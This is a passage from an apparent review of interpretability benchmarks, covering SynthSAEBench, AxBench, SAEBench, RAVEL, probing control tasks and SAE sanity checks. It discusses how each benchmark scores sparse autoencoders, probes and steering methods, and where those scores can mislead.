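About two-thirds of the features also belong to trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, and never at the same time as a sibling, just as a golden retriever has to be a dog and a dog can't be a bird. Because "golden retriever" never occurs without "dog", an SAE trained to use few latents can represent both features with its "golden retriever" latent. Its "dog" latent then does not fire when the dog is a golden retriever.

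### Scoring an SAE against known features

Because the true directions are known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can score an SAE in two ways that ordinary models don't allow. First, they pair latents one to one with true features to maximize total similarity, and report the pairs' average similarity. This score measures whether the SAE's dictionary contains the right directions.

The other score checks whether a latent fires when it should. They match each latent with the true feature closest to it and treat it as a detector. Precision P is the share of the latent's firings at which the feature was present, and recall R is the share of the feature's firings that the latent caught. The two are combined as

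F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Doing well on one score doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of the features more variable, every type of SAE got better at finding directions and worse at detecting firings. Strong firings make a direction easier to find, but weak ones are hard to distinguish from the noise caused by overlapping features.

They trained five designs, each with 4,096 latents, at several sparsity levels, with five random starts per level. In the table, "recovery" refers to both scores.

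| Design | How it limits or selects latents | Reconstruction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the sum of all activity | Poor | Poor |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest latents across a batch of inputs | Middling | Middling |
| JumpReLU | Silences any latent below a learned threshold | Middling | Middling |
| Matryoshka | Keeps the strongest, and must also rebuild the activation from its first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents alone | Poor | Best |
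| Matching Pursuit | Picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next | Best | Poor |

Even the Matryoshka design peaked at an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. SAEs don't get those labels, but the probes' success shows that the activations contained information the SAEs missed, and that a linear rule could recover those features almost perfectly.

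Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their artificial activations are realistic enough to be informative because SAEs trained on real language models behave in the same ways. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of their latents despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally. SAEs in both settings also perform worse than supervised probes, and they gain recall but lose precision as more latents become active.

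Five matching patterns are decent evidence, though the builders knew all of them beforehand and chose settings that would produce realistic training. Tuning alone is a less likely explanation because the main result held when they varied the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the trees. The Matryoshka design stayed ahead on recovery, and Matching Pursuit stayed ahead on reconstruction.

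The most useful finding explains a problem with Matching Pursuit SAEs that researchers working with real models had noticed but could not diagnose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the features fixed and varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and the other SAE designs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better but recovered the true features less well. They attribute this to the extra freedom the SAE gains by selecting latents one after another. After each subtraction, it can select any latent that happens to point towards what is left, and such latents are more common when the directions overlap more. This reduces the error even though the latent has nothing to do with the features that fired. Establishing this required knowing the true features and being able to vary their overlap.

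### How easy the test is

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. SAEs rest on the assumption that a model represents things as directions and adds them up. When an SAE does badly on a real model, the reason may be that the model does not work that way. In SynthSAEBench the assumption is true by construction, so it cannot explain a failure, and a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model.

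The reasoning resembles the case for easy questions about birth cities, and it has a similar condition, that the test must not be harder than working with a real model in some other respect. SynthSAEBench may not meet this condition. It calculates that its features overlap more than trillions of features would in a large modern model, which has many more dimensions. It instead compares its overlap to that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but nobody knows how many features such a model has. An SAE that struggles with this much overlap might do better in a wider network.

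The benchmark also gives the SAEs a quarter as many latents as there are features, which by itself makes a latent more likely to blend several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they did this deliberately, because SAEs on real models probably have too few latents as well, and they want designs that recover some features cleanly even when there isn't room for all. That is a reasonable goal, but a score below 1 can then reflect the shortage of latents as well as a weakness of the design.

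They conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the assumption about directions. Their results show that the SAEs are at fault on their synthetic data, but ruling out a problem with the assumption would require evidence from real models, where both could be at fault. For instance, a model might represent a concept as a curve, as researchers have found for the days of the week, which lie on a circle. In their limitations section, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be linear, and warn of "unknown unknowns" that they did not think to model.

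### A hidden variable in readable text

InterpBench and SynthSAEBench make little or no use of readable text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tries to keep the text readable while still knowing something about what produced it. He asks whether a network that learns to predict text also learns to track a hidden variable that influenced the writing, as a reader might track the mood of a story. Earlier experiments found that small transformers do this, but those experiments used artificial sequences of symbols in which the hidden variable determined everything.

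Jerpelea had Gemma-2-2B write the text and, at every token, pushed its activations along one of eight directions taken from an existing SAE. He chose directions that were unrelated to each other and hard to spot in the resulting text. Each direction corresponds to one state of the hidden variable, and the states are arranged in a ring. After each token, the variable has a 95% chance of staying in the same state and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbouring states, so it spends about 20 tokens in a state on average. The effect on the text is slight, though "natural-looking" overstates its quality. One sample describes a game with "a relaxing feeling with a definite imperative aim".

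He produced 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each and trained a student transformer with 110 million parameters on them from scratch. The student received only the text, with no separate information about the hidden variable.

Jerpelea knows the state behind every token, but no reader could always infer it, since a few words are weak evidence. He therefore also computed the best possible guess. An ideal observer who knows the rules of the ring and the teacher's word probabilities in each state would update its belief about the state after each new token x as follows:

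new belief in state j ∝ P(x | state j) × Σ (old belief in state i) × P(move from i to j)

The sum runs over all eight states and gives the belief in state j before the new token. The first factor corrects that belief according to how well state j explains the token. The calculation is exact only if the state influences later text solely through the visible text. To ensure this, Jerpelea made the teacher reprocess the visible text, without any push, before each new token. The observer's best guess was right 76.2% of the time.

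He then trained a linear probe to predict the observer's beliefs from the student's activations. At the best layer, the probe explained 49% of the variance in those beliefs, and the state it ranked highest was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among eight states.

Little of this depends on the ring, as a second student shows. Its training text came from the same eight directions, but the variable could jump from any state to any other. Tested on the ring documents, a probe on this student still accounted for 41% of the variance and identified the right state 52% of the time. A network can evidently recognise the states from the words alone. Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference between the students to knowing which states can follow which. To check this, he looked only at the opening stretch of each document, before the variable first moved, where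 knowledge of the ring can't help. The two students did equally well there.

Jerpelea also tested whether the student arranges the states in a ring, which is a separate question from whether it tracks them. He averaged its activations over all tokens in each state and plotted the eight averages along the two directions in which they varied most. They formed a ring, in the right order. But a network that has just moved from state 2 to state 3 may still carry traces of state 2. Since the previous state is always a neighbour, such traces would pull neighbouring averages together and produce a ring by themselves. When he used only the opening stretches, before the state had changed, the ring disappeared. With ordinary text he would have had no record of when the variable moved, so he could not have made this check.

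In a more targeted search, he fitted a circle directly to the eight averages from the opening stretches, in the order of the true ring. At one layer, the circle accounted for 38% of their variance. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a ring, the true one fitted best. In the second student, and in a third trained on text without any pushes, the true order did not fit unusually well.

The ranking is convincing, but the effect is modest. Eight points can vary around their average in seven dimensions, and a circle takes up two of them, so fitting a circle to the points in a random order accounts for two-sevenths of the variance on average, or about 29%. Jerpelea suggests that the ring is faint because the planted variable matters little for predicting the next word compared with everything else in the language.

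His student learned by ordinary next-word prediction, so the objection to InterpBench's training does not apply to it, but he knows much less about its internals. He has the true state and the ideal belief at every token, but no record of which directions the student uses for them, or whether it uses them at all to predict a word. He did not intervene on the student's activations, and he describes the evidence about the ring as correlational. The planted variable is also not entirely separate from the rest of the language. The eight directions came from an SAE trained on Gemma's normal activations, and a probe on the student that had never seen altered text still guessed the state more often than chance.

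## The case for large concept benchmarks on ordinary language models

People use InterpBench's networks only to test interpretability methods, and SynthSAEBench contains no network. Some researchers would rather test methods on the models they want to understand, which learned from natural text. They also want to test hundreds of concepts, because an ordinary model handles thousands of subjects and a method that finds "birth city" may fail on error messages or legal disclaimers. Finally, they want comparisons with simple baselines such as prompting. A user can ask a model to mention apple trees, so a method that changes activations should work better than prompting or offer something prompting does not.

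Wu and colleagues built AxBench to make such comparisons. Researchers had proposed many ways to steer a model, that is, to push its output towards a concept by changing its activations, but existing benchmarks covered only a few of them, "at merely toy scales". AxBench tests whether a method can steer a model and whether it can detect a concept in text the model reads.

### From SAE labels to test questions

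AxBench starts from descriptions of SAE latents. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma-2 models, and the descriptions come from the website Neuronpedia, most of them written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions each for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They used the instruction-tuned versions of both models. One description is "Layout attributes in a UI design context". Another is "Biographical information about a person", a single concept that covers everything Ada's questions divide into six.

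The examples for each concept come from two language models:

1. GPT-4o mini answers 72 instructions and works the concept into every answer. These are the positive examples.
2. Gemma answers other instructions in its normal way. These are the negative examples, and all the concepts share them.
3. For the test set only, GPT-4o mini also writes "hard negatives". It lists words related to the concept, keeps those with a second, unrelated meaning, and writes answers that use the second meaning. For a concept about finance, it might write about the bank of a river.

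The 144 training examples for a concept cost less than a cent.

In the detection test, a method scores every token for the concept, and AxBench combines these scores into one per passage. It then computes the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive passage scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

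In the steering test, the model answers ten everyday instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. GPT-4o mini acts as the judge. It rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how closely it relates to the instruction (r) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. Wu and colleagues try 14 steering strengths, choose the one that scores best on five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five.

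In one example, Gemma-2-9B had to explain natural selection while expressing positive feelings and describing enjoyable experiences. When prompted to do this, it compared natural selection to a sculptor and received ratings of 1, 2 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 3 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. When steered with an SAE latent, it described natural selection as a successful public event and praised the participants. That answer received ratings of 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 3 / (1 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.2. Another method, applied too weakly, produced an answer with ratings of 0, 2 and 1. Its harmonic mean is 0 because the concept is missing, although its ordinary average would be 1.

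### How the methods ranked

The table shows averages over the four places.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

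Difference-in-means uses the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, also learns one direction per concept but trains it for detection and steering at once. "Prompting" for detection means asking GPT-4o mini whether the concept is present.

Prompting steered best, followed by several kinds of finetuning, which scored between 0.62 and 0.74. Difference-in-means, probes and ReFT-r1 did not differ significantly in detecting concepts. The detection ranking changed little when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of passages contained the concept, as might happen in ordinary text.

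Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, which a benchmark that tested only detection would not have shown.

Each concept began as the description of a particular SAE latent, but that latent detected the concept poorly, with an average score of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent that best separated the training examples, the average rose to 0.917. The dictionaries must often have contained a latent that fitted the description much better than the one it came from. However, choosing better detectors did not improve steering.

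### Sixteen thousand concepts

Wu and colleagues also released Concept16K, a set of training data for nearly all the concepts they had collected. It covers 15,582 concepts for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and 16,000 for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with over a million examples for each model. They used it to train one direction per concept with difference-in-means and another with ReFT-r1, producing labelled dictionaries about as large as an SAE's.

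With so many concepts, AxBench could also test whether directions follow a pattern that extends to new ones. It trained a model to predict a concept's ReFT-r1 direction from its description alone, then tested the model on 500 concepts held out of training. On Gemma-2-2B, the predicted directions detected concepts almost as well as directly trained ones, scoring 0.945 instead of 0.965, but steered less well, scoring 0.415 instead of 0.509. In another experiment, a single linear map with an offset translated directions from one Gemma model to the other with little loss in detection. A benchmark with only six relations would have far too few examples to fit such a map.

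### Later challenges to the ranking

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained interventions on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. Adding the intervention should make the model prefer the answer with the concept, and reversing it should make the model prefer the other. On Gemma-2-2B, small adapters trained this way scored about 0.80, compared with about 0.71 for prompting. Prompting scored higher on larger models, reaching 1.55 on Gemma-3-27B, compared with 1.27 for the paper's best single direction.

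A less prominent result in the same paper shows that a method's rank in AxBench can depend heavily on how well somebody tuned it. The original AxBench included a simple steering vector, trained to make the positive answers more likely, which finished last with an average steering score of 0.03. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained nearly the same kind of vector with the same objective, but varied its strength during training and searched more widely for good settings. Their vector averaged 0.65 at the same four places.

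The choice of concepts matters too. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, object that AxBench takes its concepts from SAE descriptions and its test instructions from a general collection. Their own benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 concepts at three levels of detail, with questions written for each. A broad target is to express autonomy, a narrower one is to express it through self-directed choice, and the narrowest is to include the word "self-authored". On Gemma-2-9B, they obtained these overall scores for personality, on a scale from 0 to 4:

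| Method | Broad | Narrower | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference-in-means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |

Prompting still did best on average across all of Xu and colleagues' targets. Difference-in-means had done much worse than prompting in AxBench, but here it roughly matched prompting on broad traits. It failed almost completely when the answer had to contain a particular word.

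The most recent challenge is *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026), which trained adapters for a model's attention layers on the Concept16K data and tested them on other concepts. It reports higher AxBench scores than prompting on all six models tested, for example 1.51 against 1.05 on Gemma-2-2B. These margins are hard to compare with earlier ones because the paper's totals match the harmonic mean of the three average ratings, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results. Suppose one answer is rated 2, 2 and 2 and another is rated 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's procedure gives (2 + 0) / 2 = 1. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.5. Averaging first therefore lowers the score much less when a method sometimes leaves out the concept.

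Their success is also weak evidence about interpretability. The method uses the same adapters for every concept and gives the model the concept together with the instruction, so it resembles finetuning a model to follow such requests. It does not identify a direction for any particular concept.

### Testing SAEs in several ways

AxBench tests an SAE one latent at a time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, wanted a fuller comparison of SAE designs, because most developers had judged new designs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active latents. SAEBench uses eight measures:

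| Measure | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then use the description to predict which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Train a probe for a known concept on only one latent, or a few |
| Feature absorption | Look for words on which a latent such as "starts with S" fails to fire and other latents take over |
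| Unlearning | Suppress latents linked to biology and check that only the model's biology answers get worse |
| Spurious correlation removal | Take a classifier of professions that partly relies on gender, remove the gender latents and check whether it improves |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Remove the latents for one class and check that only the probe for that class suffers |
| RAVEL | Change one attribute of an entity and check that its other attributes stay the same |

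The loss recovered compares three levels of prediction error:

(H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero)

Suppose the model's error is 2 normally, 10 when researchers set the activation to zero, and 3 when they replace it with the SAE's reconstruction. The score is (3 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.875. The score can be high even if no latent has a clear meaning.

SAEBench introduces the two measures that remove latents, for classifiers and for probes. Karvonen and colleagues argue that these measures are stricter than steering. A few important latents may be enough to steer a model even if the concept is spread over many others, but removing the concept completely requires finding all the latents that carry it.

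They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, varying dictionary size and the number of active latents. Better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on the other measures. The Matryoshka design reconstructed activations slightly less well than the other designs but came first on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later reproduced this pattern with artificial features.

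SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with each other. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods outperform SAEs on several of its tasks, which they kept to cover a wide range of abilities. The top-ranked SAE design may therefore not be the best tool for a task. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines whether the benchmark's measures are dependable.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) trained classifiers on SAE latents and on ordinary activations across more than 100 datasets. It made the task harder with scarce examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data, conditions under which clean, concept-like latents ought to help most. Classifiers on SAE latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers brought no consistent improvement. The number of datasets matters because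 they differ so much. In one comparison of methods, every score on one dataset was at least 0.99, while scores on another ranged from 0.55 to 0.86. A researcher with only a handful of datasets could easily have reported that SAEs performed better.

### RAVEL's table of real facts

RAVEL combines an ordinary model with a small, fixed ontology. Like the benchmark with Ada, it is built from a table of entities and attributes, but the entities are real and the tests use facts the model has already learned. A method has to change the model's answer about one attribute, such as the country Paris is in, without changing its answers about the others, such as the language spoken there.

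Suppose a researcher wants the model to place Paris in Japan. In SAEBench's version of the test, the SAE encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo". A trained mask selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and the decoder turns the altered code back into an activation. The model should then complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", but its answer for the language spoken in Paris should still be French. The cause score is how often the target attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score is how often other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average.

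Both scores are necessary because copying Tokyo's entire activation would change the language as well as the country, while doing nothing would change neither. Either extreme could score 1 on one measure and 0 on the other, for an average of 0.5, so a total near 0.5 does not show that a method has separated country from language. A harmonic mean would have given both extremes a score of 0.

The table also contains real-world correlations. Country and language usually go together, and the model learned both from uncontrolled text, so separating them is probably harder than separating two attributes that a designer assigned at random. But researchers cannot balance real facts, as they can with facts about invented people, or know which sentences the model learned them from.

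*RAVEL* compares five families of methods on Llama2-7B. The best was a version of Distributed Alignment Search, which learns a set of directions so that swapping the activation's values along them changes the answer as intended. This version trained the directions to change the target attribute while preserving the others. Some pairs of attributes were harder to separate than others, and the separation emerged gradually across the model's layers. A benchmark with a yes-or-no label for each concept would not have shown which attributes the methods confuse.

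### Errors from generated labels and text

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the Neuronpedia descriptions used in AxBench tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract ideas, and they attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to this. But the concept list should also favour SAEs in one respect, because every concept on it came from an SAE latent. Choosing latents with training examples improved detection but not steering, so poor descriptions can explain much of the gap in detection but little of the gap in steering.

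Another problem is that a classifier can often detect the concept from the words in the generated text alone. One that only counts words, with no access to Gemma's activations, reached 0.914 in detection, close to the best score of 0.942. GPT-4o mini had instructions to include the concept even if the answer became somewhat incoherent. For the concept of online gambling, one answer about noble houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire* compares them to slot machines and roulette chips.

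Hard negatives should expose detectors that rely on words, but AxBench has few. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) counts 36 positives, 36 ordinary negatives and two to eight hard negatives per concept in a ten-concept version of the benchmark. The size of the full test sets implies an average of about four hard negatives per concept. A detector that ranked all four above every positive would still reach an AUROC of 36/40 = 0.90 if it ranked every positive above every ordinary negative.

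A detector that recognised only GPT-4o mini's style could do better still. It would separate the positives from the ordinary negatives, which Gemma wrote, but would rank the hard negatives at random against the positives, because GPT-4o mini wrote both. Its expected AUROC would be (36 + 2)/40 = 0.95, higher than any average in the AxBench table. There is no evidence that the tested methods worked this way, but an overall AUROC can't rule it out.

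Scoring the hard negatives separately is a simple improvement. Balasubramanian and Feizi do this for an AI agent that searches a database of activations and builds probes from what it finds. They report that the agent's AUROC on hard negatives was 0.10 higher than that of a language model trained to answer questions about activations. However, the comparison uses only ten concepts with a few hard negatives each, which is a small sample.

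### Errors from judges and instructions

AxBench also relies on GPT-4o mini to rate the steered answers. Wu and colleagues used three separate ratings because a judge that gave only one usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. Still, one of their published examples has implausible ratings. A strongly steered answer is full of sunshine, laughter and joy and never mentions natural selection, but its printed ratings are 0 for positive feelings and 2 for relevance to the question. The example before it has the same three ratings, so this may be a copying error rather than the judge's mistake.

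Defenders can point out that the same judge rates every method and that its scores are fairly stable. When Wu, Yu and colleagues repeated identical runs three times, the highest steering scores differed by at most 0.05. However, repeating runs can't reveal a consistent bias. They also found that omitting the end-of-answer marker during training raised scores, and suspected that the judge gave longer answers higher scores. Length also clearly affected prompting, which did best on average across the models they tried with a limit of 768 tokens, whereas AxBench stops answers after 128.

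Programs can check for some concepts without a judge. Wu, Yu and colleagues wrote 20 rules that programs could check, such as using only capital letters or including several telephone numbers. They used these rules to test suppression, where the model should avoid a behaviour even when a user asks for it. Interventions suppressed the behaviour better than prompts did, which may be a reason to use them even where prompting steers better. But programs can check only concepts that have a visible form, which rules out concepts such as "positive sentiments".

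AxBench's choice of instructions is another problem. Wu, Yu and colleagues noticed that steering scores differed considerably between concepts from text, code and mathematics. AxBench trains methods on instructions that match the type of concept, such as problems from a mathematics dataset for a mathematical concept, but tests them all on general instructions. A method that learned to add a mathematical concept to solutions of arithmetic problems then has to add it to an explanation of natural selection. Prompting avoids this mismatch because it has no training stage. Between 28% and 37% of the concepts in each task are about code or mathematics, enough to affect the comparison between prompting and the trained methods.

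This explanation was a hypothesis. In response, Wu, Yu and colleagues drew all the training instructions for their Gemma-3 experiments from the general text collection. Those experiments also used larger models and longer answers, so comparing their scores with the Gemma-2 scores cannot show how much the instructions mattered. A template benchmark can easily avoid the mismatch because the same program writes the training and test questions.

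None of these repairs would show which features Gemma actually has, so if no latent matches a description, we can't tell whether the SAE missed the feature or Gemma doesn't have it. Supporters of AxBench can reply that this matters little for its main purpose, because a method that cannot make a model mention apple trees has failed to control it, whatever features the model contains. This reply is persuasive for steering, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an SAE describes the model correctly.

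### Breadth and exact answers

With a large benchmark, researchers can estimate how often a method will work on untried concepts. Suppose a method succeeds on six concepts drawn at random. A method with a true success rate of only 61% would do this about one time in 20, since 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05. For 500 successes out of 500, the same calculation gives a rate above 99%. In practice, a designer picks the six concepts, so they are not a random sample. AxBench's sample is random, but it comes from descriptions of SAE latents, and results on those may not predict success on deception or other concepts that matter for safety.

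Open-ended answers also reveal damage that short ones can hide. In AxBench, stronger steering made every method's answers less relevant to the instruction. A researcher who tests an intervention only on questions with one-word answers, such as "Chicago", may never find out that it would ruin a paragraph.

A six-relation test has exact answers, so no judge has to decide whether a swap worked. Six relations also allow only 30 swaps from one to another, so researchers can try them all and record every confusion, whereas 500 concepts would allow 249,500 swaps. AxBench tests each concept separately, and its only close comparisons are the few hard negatives. A method that finds "biographical information" could therefore get a high detection score on AxBench even if it can't distinguish where a person was born from where they work.

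## Does a high score show that the structure was in the model?

A probe that scores 99% on questions about Ada and other invented people may have found a real difference in how the model represents birth cities and work cities. Or it may have learned the labels by itself, from activations that contain little more than the wording of each question. The test may also be so easy that a method with random parts would have passed it.

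Yang and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training produced AlignSAE's slots, but still take them as evidence that GPT-2 encodes information about the relations in a linearly accessible form. Even this weaker claim is justified only if the same training would have failed on a model without that information.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the model. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from a list of 45 tags. For comparison, they created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Cat" might always be an adverb, for example. No knowledge of English helps with such labels, so a probe can succeed only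 by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are some of their results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

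The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. However, the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise arbitrary tags nearly as well as it learned real ones, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. It also often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, for plural ones. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it found separate signs of "name" and "plural" and combined them, in which case the probe, rather than ELMo, was distinguishing plural names from singular ones.

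Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared layers. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, so accuracy alone gives little evidence that the second layer had learned anything about parts of speech. The difference in selectivity was much larger, at 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. They infer that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words, while those on the second layer had to use something ELMo had learned.

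Critics questioned the control task itself. It gives each word only one tag, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the control unlike language, because pure memorisation becomes the best strategy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity seemed to mislead. The paper's prompt-based probe reached 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to an assumption that representations contain no information about random labels. An activation that identifies a word also contains what a probe needs to look up that word's random tag.

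*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number rises if the probe needs many examples or a complicated rule, so it reflects how hard it was to reach a given accuracy.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This inference is too strong, because a control task tests only for the shortcut its designers built into it. For example, a probe can fail to memorise random tags and still identify birth-city questions by detecting the word "born".

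A better control tests for the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying works more often for early positions in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on these shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main comparison beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

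### Six relations and twelve wordings

In a small benchmark built from templates, an obvious shortcut for a probe is to recognize the template. For example, six relations with two training templates each, filled in with 1,000 invented names, produce 12,000 questions. If the activations depend mainly on the wording and hardly at all on the name, they form 12 tight clusters. A probe with about 4,600 weights then effectively has only 12 examples to learn from, each repeated 1,000 times with small variations.

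A linear classifier can fit almost any labels for 12 such clusters. Call their centres h₁ to h₁₂ and assign each one a relation. A perfect probe needs a weight matrix W that satisfies

W hᵢ = tᵢ for i = 1, …, 12

where tᵢ has a 1 for the assigned relation and a 0 for each of the other five. Each row of W has to satisfy 12 equations and has 768 weights with which to do so. A solution always exists if none of the centres is a weighted sum of the others, which is almost certain for 12 different wordings in 768 dimensions. If the clusters are tight enough, the same W also classifies the individual questions correctly.

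There are 6¹² = 2,176,782,336 ways to assign the six relations to the 12 templates. Even if every relation must have exactly two templates, 12!/2⁶ = 7,484,400 assignments remain. Only one is correct, but a probe could reach 100% training accuracy on any of them. Testing the probe on new people doesn't rule out the wrong assignments, because the new people's questions fall into the same 12 clusters.

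Applying Hewitt and Liang's control here would mean assigning each template a random relation. The probe would score 100% on both the real and the random labels, so its selectivity would be zero. This would happen even if the model represented all six relations perfectly, so these training questions can't be used to tell whether the model represents them. Shuffling labels within a template would change nothing, because all its questions have the same label. One solution would be to define an invented word at the start of each prompt. If "dax" means birth city in half of the prompts and work city in the rest, the same question, "What is Ada's dax?", can have either label.

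The evidence therefore has to come from held-out templates. With two of these per relation, a probe that had memorised an arbitrary assignment would get about 2 of the 12 right on average, and its chance of getting 6 or more right is below 1%. A score of 11 or 12 is strong evidence that the probe has found something that the wordings of a relation share. But the sample size is 12 no matter how many names the researchers insert, and misreading one template lowers the score by about eight percentage points.

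The different wordings may still share a keyword, which the probe could detect instead of the relation. Putting words for both relations into every question removes the simplest version of this clue. Researchers can also train the same probe on a randomly initialised GPT-2. This network has learned nothing about births or jobs, but it still gives the token "born" its own vector, so a probe that succeeds there is probably detecting the words.

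### Information that a model encodes but does not need

A probe can pass all these tests and still find information that the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They arranged the training data so that certain properties, such as the tense of a sentence, could not help with the judgement. Probes could still recover these properties from the models' representations. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors given to the models as input. In artificial tasks, probes recovered a property well above chance even when it occurred in the data only as random noise.

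Language models may keep information they don't need because nothing in training removes it. If a question contains the word "born", later activations may carry traces of that word even if the model doesn't need them to retrieve the answer, "Boston".

Interventions can distinguish the two cases. If researchers remove the probe's direction from the activation and the model still outputs "Boston", the model either doesn't depend on that direction or has another copy of the information. A successful swap test is more informative than a removal because many kinds of damage can make a model fail, but few would make it produce one particular correct answer.

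Scores from interventions can also depend on choices that researchers rarely report. To measure the importance of an SAE latent, they often switch it off at the token where it is most active and record how much the model's predictions change. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the SAE under test therefore determines which token is used. He trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, so that each latent started with the same meaning in all six. In Gemma-2-2B, any two of these SAEs had the same most active token for only 13.9% of latents.

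This made different latents seem to matter in different SAEs. These differences accounted for 7.6% of the variance in measured effects when each SAE selected its own tokens, but for an amount indistinguishable from zero when Noël measured all six SAEs at the same tokens. A template benchmark can easily avoid the problem by measuring at a position fixed in advance, such as the last token of the question.

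### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual SAE scores show that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. They began with artificial activations whose features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a weighted sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time, to match the data.

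They scored reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always outputs the average activation. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs explained between 67% and 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features (BatchTopK recovered 3).

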